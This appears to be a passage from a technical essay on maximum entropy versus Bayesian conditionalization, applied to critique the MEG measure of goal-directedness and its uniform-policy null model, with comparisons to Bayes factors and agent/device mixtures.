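The philosopher Bas van Fraassen published a better-known case in 1981. Private Judy Benjamin is lost in a region with a Red half and a Blue half. Each half has a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and Judy gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Her headquarters then radios her that if she is in the Red half, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

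The message is only about where she is if she is in Red territory, so it seems to give her no reason to change her probability of being in Blue. Yet maximum entropy raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.53. Philosophers usually describe the calculation as minimising relative entropy, which means changing the prior as little as possible. With a uniform prior, this gives the same result as maximising entropy.

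To see why it rises, let r be the probability of Red. The entropy of Judy's distribution is the entropy of the choice between Red and Blue plus the average entropy of her location within each half:

H = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r) + 0.56r + 0.69(1 − r)

The message reduces the entropy inside Red from 0.69 nats (even odds) to 0.56 (odds of 3 to 1) but leaves the entropy inside Blue at 0.69, so moving some probability from Red to Blue raises the total entropy. Total entropy is highest when the odds of Red to Blue are e^0.56 to e^0.69, or about 1.75 to 2. Red's two areas then have probabilities of 0.351 and 0.117, and Blue's have 0.266 each.

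More extreme odds have a larger effect. With odds of 9 to 1 the probability of Blue rises to 0.59, and if the message rules out Red's Second Company area, it rises to 0.67. Odds that favour the Second Company area also raise it, and even odds leave it at 0.50, so no message about the odds can lower it. As with the die, Judy can follow both rules only if she is certain that the odds will be even. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proved in 1986 that, under very weak conditions, minimising relative entropy cannot match conditionalization for information of the form "the probability of U given V is α".

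Judy can still conditionalize if her outcome space includes more than the four areas. Suppose her chance of landing in the Headquarters Company area, if she lands in Red, is an unknown number θ that is independent of whether she lands in Red. Learning that θ is 3/4 then changes the probabilities within Red but leaves Blue at 0.50. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, argue that ordinary conditionalization can handle the problem in this general way and that its answers agree fully with intuition.

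### How the information arose

Conditionalization can also go wrong if the outcome space is too small. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) compares a "naive" space, which lists only the facts of interest, with a "sophisticated" one, which also includes what one might have heard in each case. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Conditionalizing in the naive space on "not door 3" gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each. But the host had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, and could have opened door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1. If the host chooses at random in that case, door 2 has a probability of 2/3.

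Conditionalizing on a message in the naive space is correct exactly when the message is equally likely under every possibility it leaves open, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. In the puzzle, the host always opens door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so the condition holds for the message "not door 3" only if the host also always opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. Similarly, it holds for "not door 2" only if the host always opens door 2 when the car is behind door 1. The host cannot do both, so the condition cannot hold for both messages. When the possible messages never overlap, as with "odd" and "even", the condition always holds.

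If headquarters tells Judy she is not in Red's Second Company area, that eliminates one of her four possibilities. Conditionalizing in the naive space then raises the probability of Blue to 2/3, as maximum entropy does. This is correct if headquarters was answering "Am I in Red's Second Company area?" But suppose headquarters knew only that the flight plan put any drop in Red in the Headquarters Company area. It would then have said the same thing wherever she landed, so the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2.

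Information can also change some probabilities without making anything certain. If Judy glimpses a flag in poor light and becomes 70 per cent sure that she is in Red, Jeffrey conditioning gives Red a probability of 0.7 and keeps the relative probabilities within each half the same. Grünwald and Halpern show that this agrees with conditionalizing in the sophisticated space if an even stricter version of coarsening at random holds. When all the possible messages divide the outcomes in the same way, at least some priors satisfy this condition.

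Minimising relative entropy gives the same answers as Jeffrey conditioning in these cases. It can also handle information about overlapping events, but the agreement almost disappears there. Suppose rain and wind each may or may not occur, and we give each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. Two forecasts are equally likely. One puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent and wind at 60 per cent, and the other puts them at 30 and 40 per cent. Maximum entropy treats rain and wind as independent, so the probability of both would be 0.42 after the first forecast and 0.12 after the second. The average is 0.27, whereas conditionalization requires it to equal the initial probability of 0.25.

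Grünwald and Halpern prove that with two possible messages of this kind, minimising relative entropy can match conditionalization for both only if each message reduces to a case for Jeffrey conditioning. That happens when updating on one of the two stated probabilities automatically produces the other. In the weather example, a forecast of 70 per cent for rain and 50 per cent for wind would qualify, but two numbers picked at random almost never would.

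### Whether a constraint can have a prior probability

Friedman and Shimony assign a prior probability to each possible mean, and some defenders of maximum entropy, including Jaynes, have denied that this makes sense. "The mean is 2.5" describes a probability distribution, not something that might happen when we throw the die, so it is not an event in the outcome space.

This would block the derivation, but we have to get constraints from some source. For example, we might find a certificate in the die's box, and we can anticipate the event "the certificate gives a mean of 2.5". Another version of the argument uses no prior probabilities for means. Friedman notes that information about the mean can never raise the probability of the middle value and almost always lowers it. If we know this in advance, our present probability of that value seems too high.

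A trader could take advantage of it. Before we open the box, we think 33p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the next throw is a 2, so we buy one. The certificate gives a mean of 2.5, and we now think 27p is fair, so we sell the ticket back. We lose 6p however the die lands, and we would have lost something with any mean other than 2. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, also find this kind of updating incoherent, but they offer an interpretation of Jaynes that avoids the problem.

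Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the paper "Jaynes's maximum entropy prescription and probability theory"*, saw no problem in the result. They argued that "the expected value is 2" and "I have no reason to choose one value over another" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman replied that this assumes the principle in dispute. A certificate that gives a mean of 2 contains information about the die, unlike an empty box, so the two situations are equivalent only for someone who already accepts maximum entropy. Two other defenders, Gage and Hestenes, pointed out that a uniform distribution already implies an expected value of 2. It does, but as Friedman says, that is only our current estimate, and we need not be certain of it.

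### Long sequences of throws

Arthur Hobson accepted the certainty and argued that it was harmless. He applied maximum entropy to whole sequences of throws, which makes every sequence equally likely and each throw independent of the others. The average of a long sequence is then almost certain to be close to 2 for the three-sided die, or 3.5 for an ordinary one. He considered this only the best prediction from the available data, which could be wrong if the data left out something important.

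Shimony answered with the example of the die's centre of mass, which we know is somewhere inside the die. Moving it towards one face favours the opposite face. To be certain that the mean is 3.5, we would have to give zero probability to every position that makes the mean anything else, and these positions fill most of the die. Ignorance about the die's construction does not justify that. Shimony also objected to treating the throws as independent when the data don't show whether they are linked. If a long series of throws favours one face, later throws will probably favour it too, but someone who thinks all sequences are equally likely will never learn this. Shore and Johnson's proof also assumes independence without evidence for it.

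In 1985, the philosopher Brian Skyrms used the same sequences to argue that maximum entropy is a special case of conditionalization. Yu (2025) works through the method for an ordinary die with a mean of 5 in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*. We start with all sequences of N throws as equally likely, keep only those with an average close to 5, and look at how often each face appears in them. As N grows, the proportions approach the maximum entropy distribution, which rises from 0.02 for a one to 0.48 for a six. The two rules agree in this larger outcome space because almost all of the sequences we started with have averages close to 3.5, as Friedman and Shimony's result requires.

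Yu argues that this is not a defect. In an infinite space, an event with probability one need not be logically certain, so someone can still learn that the mean is 5 and conditionalize on it. Yu adds that every way of enlarging the outcome space implies some prior distribution over the evidence. If that is a fault, every enlargement has it, and conditionalization could never handle information from outside the original space.

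However, some of these distributions are much more reasonable than others. Suppose we throw the three-sided die 100 times. If all sequences are equally likely, the chance that the average will be 2.5 or more is about one in four billion. If instead we treat every possible set of probabilities for the three faces as equally likely, the chance is 13 per cent. One in four billion is far too low for an unfamiliar die. Yu replies that the alternatives also have drawbacks. For example, insisting on a uniform prior over means may require a separate updating formula for each type of evidence. That is a good reason not to insist on a uniform prior over means, but it doesn't justify a prior that practically rules out a biased die.

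The sequences do explain why maximum entropy often works. Grünwald and Halpern note that in many successful applications, the information is the average of a large number of observed outcomes. The maximum entropy distribution is then close to the result of conditionalizing in the sophisticated space. The approximation depends on how well the prior for single outcomes describes the way they arise.

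### Observed averages and expected values

In practice, people seldom learn an expected value. They turn their data into a constraint, usually by setting the expected value equal to the observed average. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) finds Jaynes's justification for this rule unsatisfactory and shows that other ways of building constraints from data lead to very different probabilities. Whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditionalization also depends crucially on which rule is used.

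If we throw the three-sided die only once and get a 3, the usual rule sets the mean to 3, which makes us certain that every later throw will also be a 3. In *Entropic Inference* (2012), the physicist Ariel Caticha regards this as a misuse of the method. From a list of throws, we can also calculate the average of their squares, their cubes or any other function, and nothing in the list determines which averages should become constraints. Caticha concludes that when data are all we have, there is no constraint to impose and maximum entropy gives no answer.

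Caticha recommends a different procedure for cases where we know that the mean is the relevant quantity but do not know its value. Maximum entropy then supplies a family of distributions, with probabilities proportional to exp(−λ × face), and we use Bayes' theorem to estimate λ from the data. If the prior for λ is p(λ), the most probable value of λ after n throws satisfies

expected value = observed average − (1/n) × d ln p(λ)/dλ

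With many throws the last term vanishes and the usual rule is approximately correct, but with few throws the prior matters. For example, if λ has a standard normal prior, a single throw of 3 gives an estimated mean of 2.39 instead of 3.

This procedure conforms to conditionalization, but it requires a different starting point. Before the first throw, our probability for face 2 is an average over the possible values of λ. No value gives more than 1/3, so the average is below 1/3 unless we are certain that λ is zero. With the standard normal prior it is 0.26. Caticha reserves the uniform distribution for complete ignorance, when we know neither which quantity is relevant nor what its value is. On this account, knowing that the mean is relevant is already information, so there is no inconsistency, but someone who knows this and is waiting to learn the mean should therefore not start from a uniform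 distribution.

Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, reach a different answer even when the sample is large. A friend throws a three-sided die from a novelty shop many times and reports only that the average was 2. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/3. But an average of 2 means only that faces 1 and 3 are equally common, so face 2 could have any probability from 0 to 1, while the other two can each have at most 1/2. If all these possibilities are equally likely, the probability of face 2 is 1/2. Neapolitan and Jiang think 1/3 would be reasonable if the shop were known to sell fair dice, because we would have had good reason to expect a fair die from the start.

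We can extend their example to other means. Suppose we begin by treating every set of probabilities for the three faces as equally likely, and then learn the true mean m. Conditionalizing gives

P(2) = (1 − |m − 2|) / 2

This probability is 1/2 for a mean of 2 and 1/4 for a mean of 2.5. It can therefore go up or down from its starting value of 1/3, and its average over all possible means is 1/3. We can thus start with a uniform distribution over the faces and conditionalize on whatever mean we learn without contradiction. The conflict arises only if we also insist on the highest-entropy distribution for each mean.

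### Is 0.53 right for Judy?

Some philosophers defend the maximum entropy answer to Judy's problem. Stefan Lukits argues that its critics misapply independence assumptions, and that an intuitive approach to the problem supports maximum entropy. Yu cites a 2020 defence by Anubav Vasudevan that, like Skyrms's argument, uses a larger outcome space.

To adapt the counting argument to Judy's case, we can imagine that many soldiers each land at random in one of the four areas, and that three-quarters of those in Red happen to be in the Headquarters Company area. This split is less surprising if fewer soldiers are in Red, just as a split of 3 to 1 among four soldiers is less surprising than a split of 300 to 100 among 400. Most arrangements with this split therefore have slightly fewer soldiers in Red than in Blue, with about 53 per cent in Blue.

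So 0.53 is correct if the message reports a coincidence among many random landings. But the odds might be 3 to 1 because pilots over Red aim for the Headquarters Company area, and in that case the uneven split is not evidence that Judy is in Blue. Lukits is right that critics cannot simply assume that the message is independent of whether she is in Red or Blue. But 0.53 also needs an assumption about where the odds came from, because the message does not show that her landing was one of many random ones.

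A similar debate concerns how to learn a statement of the form "if A, then C". One approach is to adopt the distribution closest to the old one among those that make C more probable given A. *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals* counts an account of such learning as Bayesian only if it is compatible with conditionalization or Jeffrey conditioning, so by that standard finding the closest distribution is not enough by itself.

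### Giving up conditionalization

Williamson accepts that the rules conflict and concludes that we should follow maximum entropy over conditionalization when they do. On this view, degrees of belief should fit the evidence and otherwise be as even as possible, and they need not preserve earlier beliefs. The usual complaint about Judy then begs the question, because it assumes that she should keep giving Red and Blue equal probabilities. Williamson thinks she should instead spread her probabilities as evenly as possible over the four areas. This is consistent, but it makes her answer depend on how she divides the map, which is another case of representation dependence.

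One of Williamson's objections to conditionalization is that it can be used to justify arbitrary changes of belief when new information falls outside the original outcome space. Suppose someone gives a patient a 50 per cent chance of having cancer and then, for no good reason, becomes 99 per cent sure. Conditionalization allows this person to pick any irrelevant truth that was not in the outcome space, such as that the first digit of π is 3, add it afterwards, and declare that the probability of cancer given that truth was 0.99 all along. The criticism is fair, and Grünwald and Halpern admit that Judy could hardly have set up a suitable larger space before hearing the message. It shows that conditionalization needs restrictions on the prior, but it doesn't show that conditionalization gives wrong answers when the prior is reasonable.

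In another example, Peterson is either Swedish or Norwegian. An agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Peterson is Swedish, a 20 per cent chance that 80 per cent of Scandinavians are Swedes, and a 10 per cent chance that both claims are true. If the agent learns that 80 per cent of Scandinavians are Swedes and conditionalizes, it becomes 0.1/0.2 = 50 per cent sure that Peterson is Swedish, but the evidence supports 80 per cent.

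The fault here is in the prior, which should have assigned probability 0.8 to Peterson being Swedish, given the statistic. Williamson replies that subjectivists allow any value, but grants that the disagreement would disappear if they added a rule requiring 0.8. A similar rule would not remove the conflict over the three-sided die. If we start with a prior that treats every set of probabilities as equally likely, conditionalizing on the die's mean already gives probabilities with that mean, but they still differ from the maximum entropy probabilities.

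Williamson also discusses an example of Seidenfeld's in which we know that a die's expected score is 3.5 and then learn that a throw was even. Conditionalization gives two, four and six a probability of 1/3 each, which raises the expected score to 4. If the expected score has to remain 3.5, maximum entropy gives them 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. The better answer depends on what the 3.5 describes. If it is the die's long-run average, it is still true of the die but no longer constrains what we should expect of a throw we know was even. Williamson allows that the two rules need not disagree if the constraint no longer applies.

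To show that maximum entropy permits learning, Williamson considers someone who has seen 100 black ravens. With no constraints, maximum entropy treats every sequence of colours as equally likely, so conditionalizing leaves the probability that the next raven is black at 1/2. Williamson says that the observations also impose a new constraint that this probability should be close to 1, and that statistical inference determines how close. This allows the person to learn from the ravens, but the learning happens when we turn data into a constraint, and maximum entropy does not govern that step.

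Finally, Williamson rejects arguments based on betting losses, like the one about the ticket for face 2, arguing that in some situations a trader can profit from anyone whose beliefs change at all. Suppose everyone knows that the next piece of evidence will not count against some claim, so that a person's probability for it can only rise or stay the same. A trader can buy a ticket on the claim from that person now and sell it back later at a higher price if the probability rises. But someone who conditionalizes in a space that includes how the evidence arises would already have raised the probability. The present probability must be the average of the possible later ones, so if none of them is lower, none can be higher. Someone who applies maximum entropy to the die cannot correct the ticket's price in this way, because the rule fixes the probability of face 2 both before and after the mean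 is known.

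## What that conflict does to an agency score

Computing an agency score does not require anyone to revise a belief, so the conflict between maximum entropy and conditionalization matters only when someone treats the score as evidence about a system. Everitt and colleagues use their random policy only as the zero point on a performance scale and do not propose that any system follows it. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that goal-directedness never indicates more than how well a formal model fits a system.

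But MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Under conditionalization, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probabilities under those hypotheses. The robot that turned towards its dock at 16 of 20 junctions scored 3.9 nats, which corresponds to a ratio of 47. If MEG were the logarithm of such a ratio, someone who began with even odds should now think a goal 47 times as likely as random choice.

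### Three docks

Suppose a robot chooses between three docks that supply 1, 2 and 3 units of charge, and its utility is the charge it receives. A Boltzmann robot picks the middle dock with probability

1 / (e^β + 1 + e^−β)

This is the formula for face 2 of the three-sided die, so the probability is at most 1/3, and is 1/3 only when β = 0. An observer who is unsure of β has to average over its possible values. If −1, 0 and 1 are equally likely, the three docks have probabilities of 0.36, 0.27 and 0.36. To predict 1/3 for each dock, the observer would have to be certain that β is zero, as Friedman and Shimony's observer had to be certain of the die's mean.

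Two replies to the original argument do not work here. The first is that a constraint such as "the mean is 2.5" cannot have a prior probability, but β is an ordinary unknown fact about the robot, and MEG itself estimates it. The second is to give up conditionalization, as Williamson recommends, but the argument uses only the observer's probabilities at one time, so it involves no change of belief.

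The uniform policy is therefore the hypothesis that charge makes no difference to what the robot does, not a representation of ignorance about whether the robot wants charge. An observer who adopted it to express ignorance would have ruled out the goal in advance, and conditionalizing on any record of the robot's behaviour could not change that observer's mind.

The problem does not arise when there are only two actions. A mouse with β = ln 2 goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and one with β = −ln 2 does so 20 per cent of the time. An observer who thinks these equally likely will predict 1/2 despite not knowing which β the mouse has. The problem also does not arise with more actions if they have only two different utilities, such as success and failure. The mouse example therefore does not show the problem, which can arise in environments like CliffWorld, where moves have many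 different expected utilities.

An observer might also not know which dock the robot prefers. If all six ways of assigning the utilities to the docks are equally likely, each dock has a probability of 1/3 whatever β is, the same as under the uniform policy. This match holds only for the first choice. With β = 1, the robot picks its favourite dock 67 per cent of the time, the next best 24 per cent and the worst 9 per cent, so the probability that its second choice repeats its first is 0.51, compared with 1/3 under the uniform policy.

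### A null model that does not learn

An observer who starts from the uniform policy and conditionalizes on past moves learns nothing about the next one. After 20 lefts in a row, the probability of another left is still 1/2, just as the probability of another black raven was still 1/2 after the first 100. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k lefts in n moves, which here is 21/22, or about 95 per cent.

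In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered assigning equal probability to every complete description of a world, since before any experience there seems to be no reason to prefer one. He rejected this measure because its next prediction is the same whether all, half or none of the earlier cases were positive. Using it would mean deciding "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

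Carnap proposed giving equal probability to each possible number of things with a given property, then dividing each number's probability equally among the arrangements with that number. For a single property, this leads to Laplace's rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that treating all individuals alike is not enough to guarantee learning, because giving equal weight to every complete description also treats them alike but prevents learning. Similarly, if a mouse has no interest in cheese, symmetry between its actions can justify a probability of 1/2 for its first move, but not the assumption that its later moves are independent of the first.

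Learning also limits the harm from a poor list of actions. Suppose three of a mouse's four labels count as "towards". The uniform policy then gives "towards" a probability of 3/4 at every step, and the log-probability of 20 moves towards the cheese is 8.1 nats higher than with one label for each direction. The general form of Carnap's rule is (k + w)/(n + m), where w of the m basic descriptions count as "towards". It also starts at 3/4, but after 20 moves towards the cheese it gives 23/24, compared with 21/22 for one label per direction, and the log-probability of the whole record is only 1.0 nats higher.

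A habit stays surprising under a null model that cannot learn. Suppose the candidate goals for the mouse that always goes left include being on the left. Its total MEG score is then 14 nats after 20 moves and 69 nats after 100. A null model that learns from past moves by Laplace's rule gives n lefts in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), so their surprise is only 3.0 nats after 20 moves and 4.6 after 100. Most of the apparent evidence for a goal therefore disappears once the null model expects the mouse to repeat itself.

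Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, gives a procedure for the statistical step that let the observer of the ravens learn. We find the narrowest confidence interval we are prepared to accept for the chance of a left turn, require our probability for the next left turn to lie within it, and then maximise entropy. This selects the permitted value closest to 1/2. After 20 lefts in a row, an exact 95 per cent interval runs from 0.83 to 1, so the probability of another left is 0.83. Williamson prefers this to Carnap's method because Carnap always treats the order of the observations as irrelevant, even when it matters.

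This is a reasonable defence of maximum entropy as a theory of belief, but not of MEG's null model, which omits the statistical step. A null model that followed Williamson's procedure would cut the always-left mouse's score for its 21st move from 0.69 nats to 0.18.

### The best fit is not a Bayes factor

MEG uses the value of β that best fits the behaviour, so an analyst who has only a record of that behaviour chooses β after seeing the data. To update by conditionalization, the analyst needs a Bayes factor. This is also a ratio of probabilities, but it averages over the unknown β using a prior chosen before seeing the data.

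Kager and Meester (2024), in *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values*, work out the Bayes factor for a coin when one hypothesis says that it is fair and the other treats every possible chance of heads as equally likely. For k heads in n tosses, it is

2ⁿ k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The same formula applies to a robot that turns towards its dock k times at n junctions. The table compares the formula with MEG for records of 20 junctions.

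| Turns towards the dock | MEG score (nats) | Ratio at the best-fitting β | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 14 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 47 | 10 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 1,048,576 | 49,932 |

A Bayes factor below 1 is evidence for the null model. For 12 turns out of 20, the Bayes factor favours random choice by 2.5 to 1, but MEG, which is never negative, gives the same turns a positive score.

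The gap widens as the record grows. Kager and Meester's approximation for large n implies that the logarithm of the Bayes factor is roughly the MEG score minus ½ ln(2n/π). The subtracted term is 3.2 nats for 1,000 junctions and 6.7 for a million. In one of their examples, a coin lands on one side 501,828 times in a million tosses, and the Bayes factor is almost exactly 1. A robot with the same record would score 6.7 nats, which looks like evidence of 800 to 1 in favour of a goal.

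The Bayes factor depends on the prior. The flat prior makes avoiding the dock as likely as seeking it. If we consider only robots that seek it, the Bayes factor for 16 turns out of 20 rises from 10 to about 21. No prior can raise it above 47, because the Bayes factor is an average of the likelihood ratios for different values of β, and the largest of these is 47. To reach 47, we would have to be certain before the experiment that a goal-seeking robot would have β = ln 2. Analysts could therefore reasonably report MEG as an upper limit on the evidence for this type of goal-seeking over random choice.

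The best-fit ratio also lacks a safeguard that Bayes factors have. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain that if q and p are the probabilities that two fixed hypotheses give to the data, the ratio q/p has an average of exactly 1 when p is true:

Σ p × (q/p) = Σ q = 1

The same holds if q is an average over β with a fixed prior. A random robot therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of producing a Bayes factor of 20 or more. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) notes that this limit holds even if the analyst checks continuously and stops as soon as the evidence looks strong. If q depends on a β chosen to fit the data, its values no longer add up to 1. For a random robot at 20 junctions, the best-fit ratio averages 6.3. An analyst could keep watching such a robot until its score reached any chosen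 level, though this might take an astronomical number of junctions.

Even a correct Bayes factor against the uniform policy would not show that the system has a goal. Chugg and colleagues give the example of using the compression program zip to test whether bits are random. If zip can shorten a string substantially, the bits are probably not fair coin tosses. Each bit saved doubles the ratio of the string's probability under a distribution based on zip's compressed file lengths to its probability under fair coin tosses. But nobody would conclude that zip's distribution produced the string. Likewise, a Boltzmann policy may predict a system's behaviour better than the uniform policy does without describing how the system works.

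We can compare two hypotheses about the always-left mouse. The goal hypothesis is that it wants to be on the left, and its chance of turning left measures the strength of that preference. The habit hypothesis is that it has a fixed chance of turning left. If every value of that chance is equally likely under each hypothesis, both give n lefts in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1). The Bayes factor between them is therefore exactly 1 however long the record is, while the MEG score keeps growing.

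### How fitting raises the score of a random system

MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG can be estimated from recorded runs by replacing the expected value in its formula with an average over the runs, and that this estimate is unbiased and consistent. In simple cases like the robot's, it is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true score with enough data. But it is unbiased only for a forecasting policy chosen in advance, and taking the maximum over policies makes it biased.

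For example, the coin-tossing robot has a true score of zero. Its estimated score is zero when its turns split exactly evenly and positive otherwise, so the average estimate is above zero. For 20 junctions, that average is 0.51 nats in total.

This agrees with a standard large-sample result. When the null model is true, twice the logarithm of the best-fit ratio approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose mean is the number of fitted parameters. Fitting one parameter therefore adds about half a nat to the total score, however long the record is. The robot that seeks its dock 80 per cent of the time has a true score of 3.9 nats over 20 junctions, but its estimated score averages about 4.4. This bias is negligible when the goal is known and the record is long.

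It matters much more when the goal is unknown. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to turn left or right in each of ten rooms, and the class of utility functions allows a separate preference in each room, which means fitting ten parameters. If the robot visits each room 20 times, its score will average 5.1 nats, which looks like 170 to 1 evidence for a goal. If it visits each room only once, some utility function will predict all ten moves, and the robot will get the maximum score of 6.9 nats whatever it does.

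MacDermott and colleagues suggest leaving the system's own actions out of its possible goals. Doing so does not remove this bias, because a flexible utility function over outcomes can also fit chance patterns in a short record. Their CliffWorld scores avoid the problem because the algorithm used the policies themselves instead of samples of behaviour. Anyone scoring a deployed system from its logs would have to deal with the bias.

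### Which claims survive

The claim about belief is that an observer who knows only that a system has no goals should expect each action with equal probability. The argument about the three docks refutes the broader idea that the uniform policy expresses ignorance about a system. It does not refute the claim about belief if having no goals means β = 0, because the observer then already knows β. The failure to learn is a more serious problem for the claim, since a system without a goal may still have habits. The claim can hold for the first move, but after 20 moves to the left it does not hold for the 21st unless the observer also knows that the moves are independent.

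Neither argument affects the claim that systems without goals behave as if they were tossing coins. If they did, an observer who knew this would be right to give another left a probability of 1/2 after any number of lefts. The evidence against the claim comes from untrained networks and other systems that behave regularly without a goal.

The uniform policy can also still serve as the zero by convention, because an agreed zero does not have to express anyone's beliefs. Choosing the best-fitting β does not move that zero, but it makes the distance from zero an unreliable measure of evidence. It also makes random systems usually score slightly above zero when an analyst estimates MEG from records. The formula of Everitt and colleagues avoids this upward bias if the two ends of its scale are known. Its score changes in proportion to the system's return and can be negative, so a random system's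 good and bad luck cancel out on average.

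## Which null models could replace the uniform policy

Systems without goals have habits, but the uniform policy doesn't include any and can't be fitted to them. Several researchers have proposed null models that account for habits better. Each requires choices or data that the uniform policy does not, and most can hide a real goal if an analyst makes poor choices.

### Device models

One remedy is to model systems without goals in as much detail as systems with them. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of model. A device model maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent model specifies a goal and derives the actions that would serve it.

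An observer does not know in advance which device or which goal to consider, so they average over many of each. The device mixture is a weighted average of the probabilities that different device models give to the system's actions, with weights fixed beforehand:

M_d = Σ w_d × P(actions | inputs, device d)

The agent mixture M_g is the same kind of average over goals. If the observer begins with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

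P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The ratio of the two mixtures is a proper Bayes factor, so it does not have the upward bias that MEG gets from choosing β after seeing the data.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices could react only to the kind of cell in front of them and to their own last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, that makes 24 contexts and about 3 × 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. Within each context, the mixture predicts the next move by a four-option version of Laplace's rule. If a move followed k of the n earlier visits to a context, its probability on the next visit is (k + 1)/(n + 4).

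Suppose a system goes round a small square, so that each of four contexts comes up six times and the same move follows it each time. The six moves in one context have a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 = 1/84. The 24 moves therefore have a total surprise of 4 ln 84 = 17.7 nats, compared with 24 ln 4 = 33.3 nats under the uniform policy.

Each agent model pursued one of the four balloons. It took a best move with probability 1 − ε and a different move otherwise, with every value of ε equally likely at the start. The table gives the surprise of several paths in nats, and a lower number means the model describes the path better.

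| Path | Device mixture | Agent mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Roundabout route to a balloon, 66 steps | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The path that changes direction favours an agent only because the agent model could switch goals along the way. Without switching, the model's surprise at that path was 92.1 nats, and the path would have counted as a device's. As in CliffWorld, a system's pursuit of goals can go undetected when the model of how it pursues them is poor.

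The wall-following result is weaker than it looks. Orseau and colleagues grant that one might be tempted to say the system wants to avoid walls, but all four of their goals were balloons, so the agent mixture could not use that description. (The posterior they print for this path implies a gap of 17.2 nats instead of 25.5, so one of the figures must be wrong, though either would overwhelmingly favour the device.)

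Using the uniform policy as the null would have led to the same conclusion about circling, because its surprise over the 25 moves is 34.7 nats, lower than the agent mixture's. The choice of null matters more for the roundabout route. The agent mixture's surprise there is 19.5 nats lower than the uniform policy's but only 11.5 nats lower than the device mixture's, so switching the null from the uniform policy to the device mixture cuts the odds in favour of an agent from about 280 million to 1 to about 98,000 to 1. Presumably a device that tends to keep going in the same direction also predicts many of the moves.

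For the random moves, the uniform policy has the lowest surprise of the three models, at 100 ln 4 = 138.6 nats. The device mixture's surprise is 3 nats higher because it gives weight to habits that the moves do not have. The agent mixture's surprise is higher still, and the observer ends up 92 per cent sure that the system is a device.

A thermostat is harder to classify because describing it as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that one can treat as having a goal.

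Suppose a thermostat decides 100 times whether to heat, half of them in a cold room, and never makes a mistake. Its MEG score is 69 nats. A device mixture with one context for "too cold" and one for "warm enough" gives the record a probability of 1/51 × 1/51, while an agent mixture with this single goal gives it 1/101. The odds favour the agent by 26 to 1, but only because the agent mixture has one error rate to estimate and the device mixture has two. If the analyst had started with 26 equally likely goals, of which only this one fitted, the odds would be about even. The odds for a thermostat therefore depend on details of how the analyst sets up the mixtures, but they never come close to the e⁶⁹ to 1 implied by a comparison with random choice.

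On this approach, a system can count as an agent without planning. Orseau and colleagues cite the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is short.

MacDermott and colleagues call *Agents and Devices* the work most closely related to theirs. They improved on its model of goal pursuit but replaced its device mixture with the uniform policy, which is worse for telling goals from habits. Xu and Rivera write that drawing policies uniformly is a rough approximation of the device mixture, and that the original definition seems more elegant. The uniform policy is much easier to apply, because the device mixture needs a list of contexts. Twenty-four contexts are enough for a triangle in a grid, but nobody has a comparable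 list for a language model.

### Priors that favour simple programs

An observer who does not want to pick the devices by hand can include every computable one. The Solomonoff prior gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, and the resulting mixture learns any habit that a program can describe. However long the record is, the mixture's total surprise exceeds that of the right program by at most ℓ ln 2 nats, or at most 14 nats for a habit that takes 20 bits to describe.

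The problem with the mixture is that it also includes agents. One of its programs is an interpreter that reads a description of a goal, plans how to achieve it and outputs the actions. If the interpreter is c bits long, describing an agent as a device takes at most c bits more than describing its goal. If goals also get weights of 2^−ℓ, the odds in favour of an agent cannot exceed 2^c, however long the record. In a programming language with planning built in, c would be close to zero, and no behaviour could be much evidence of a goal.

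Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which also penalises programs for long running times and so heavily penalises the interpreter. This creates the opposite problem: the agent models are still not penalised for the time they spend planning, so nearly everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description. The factor of two doesn't follow from the theory, so the classification of close cases depends on a number the analyst picks.

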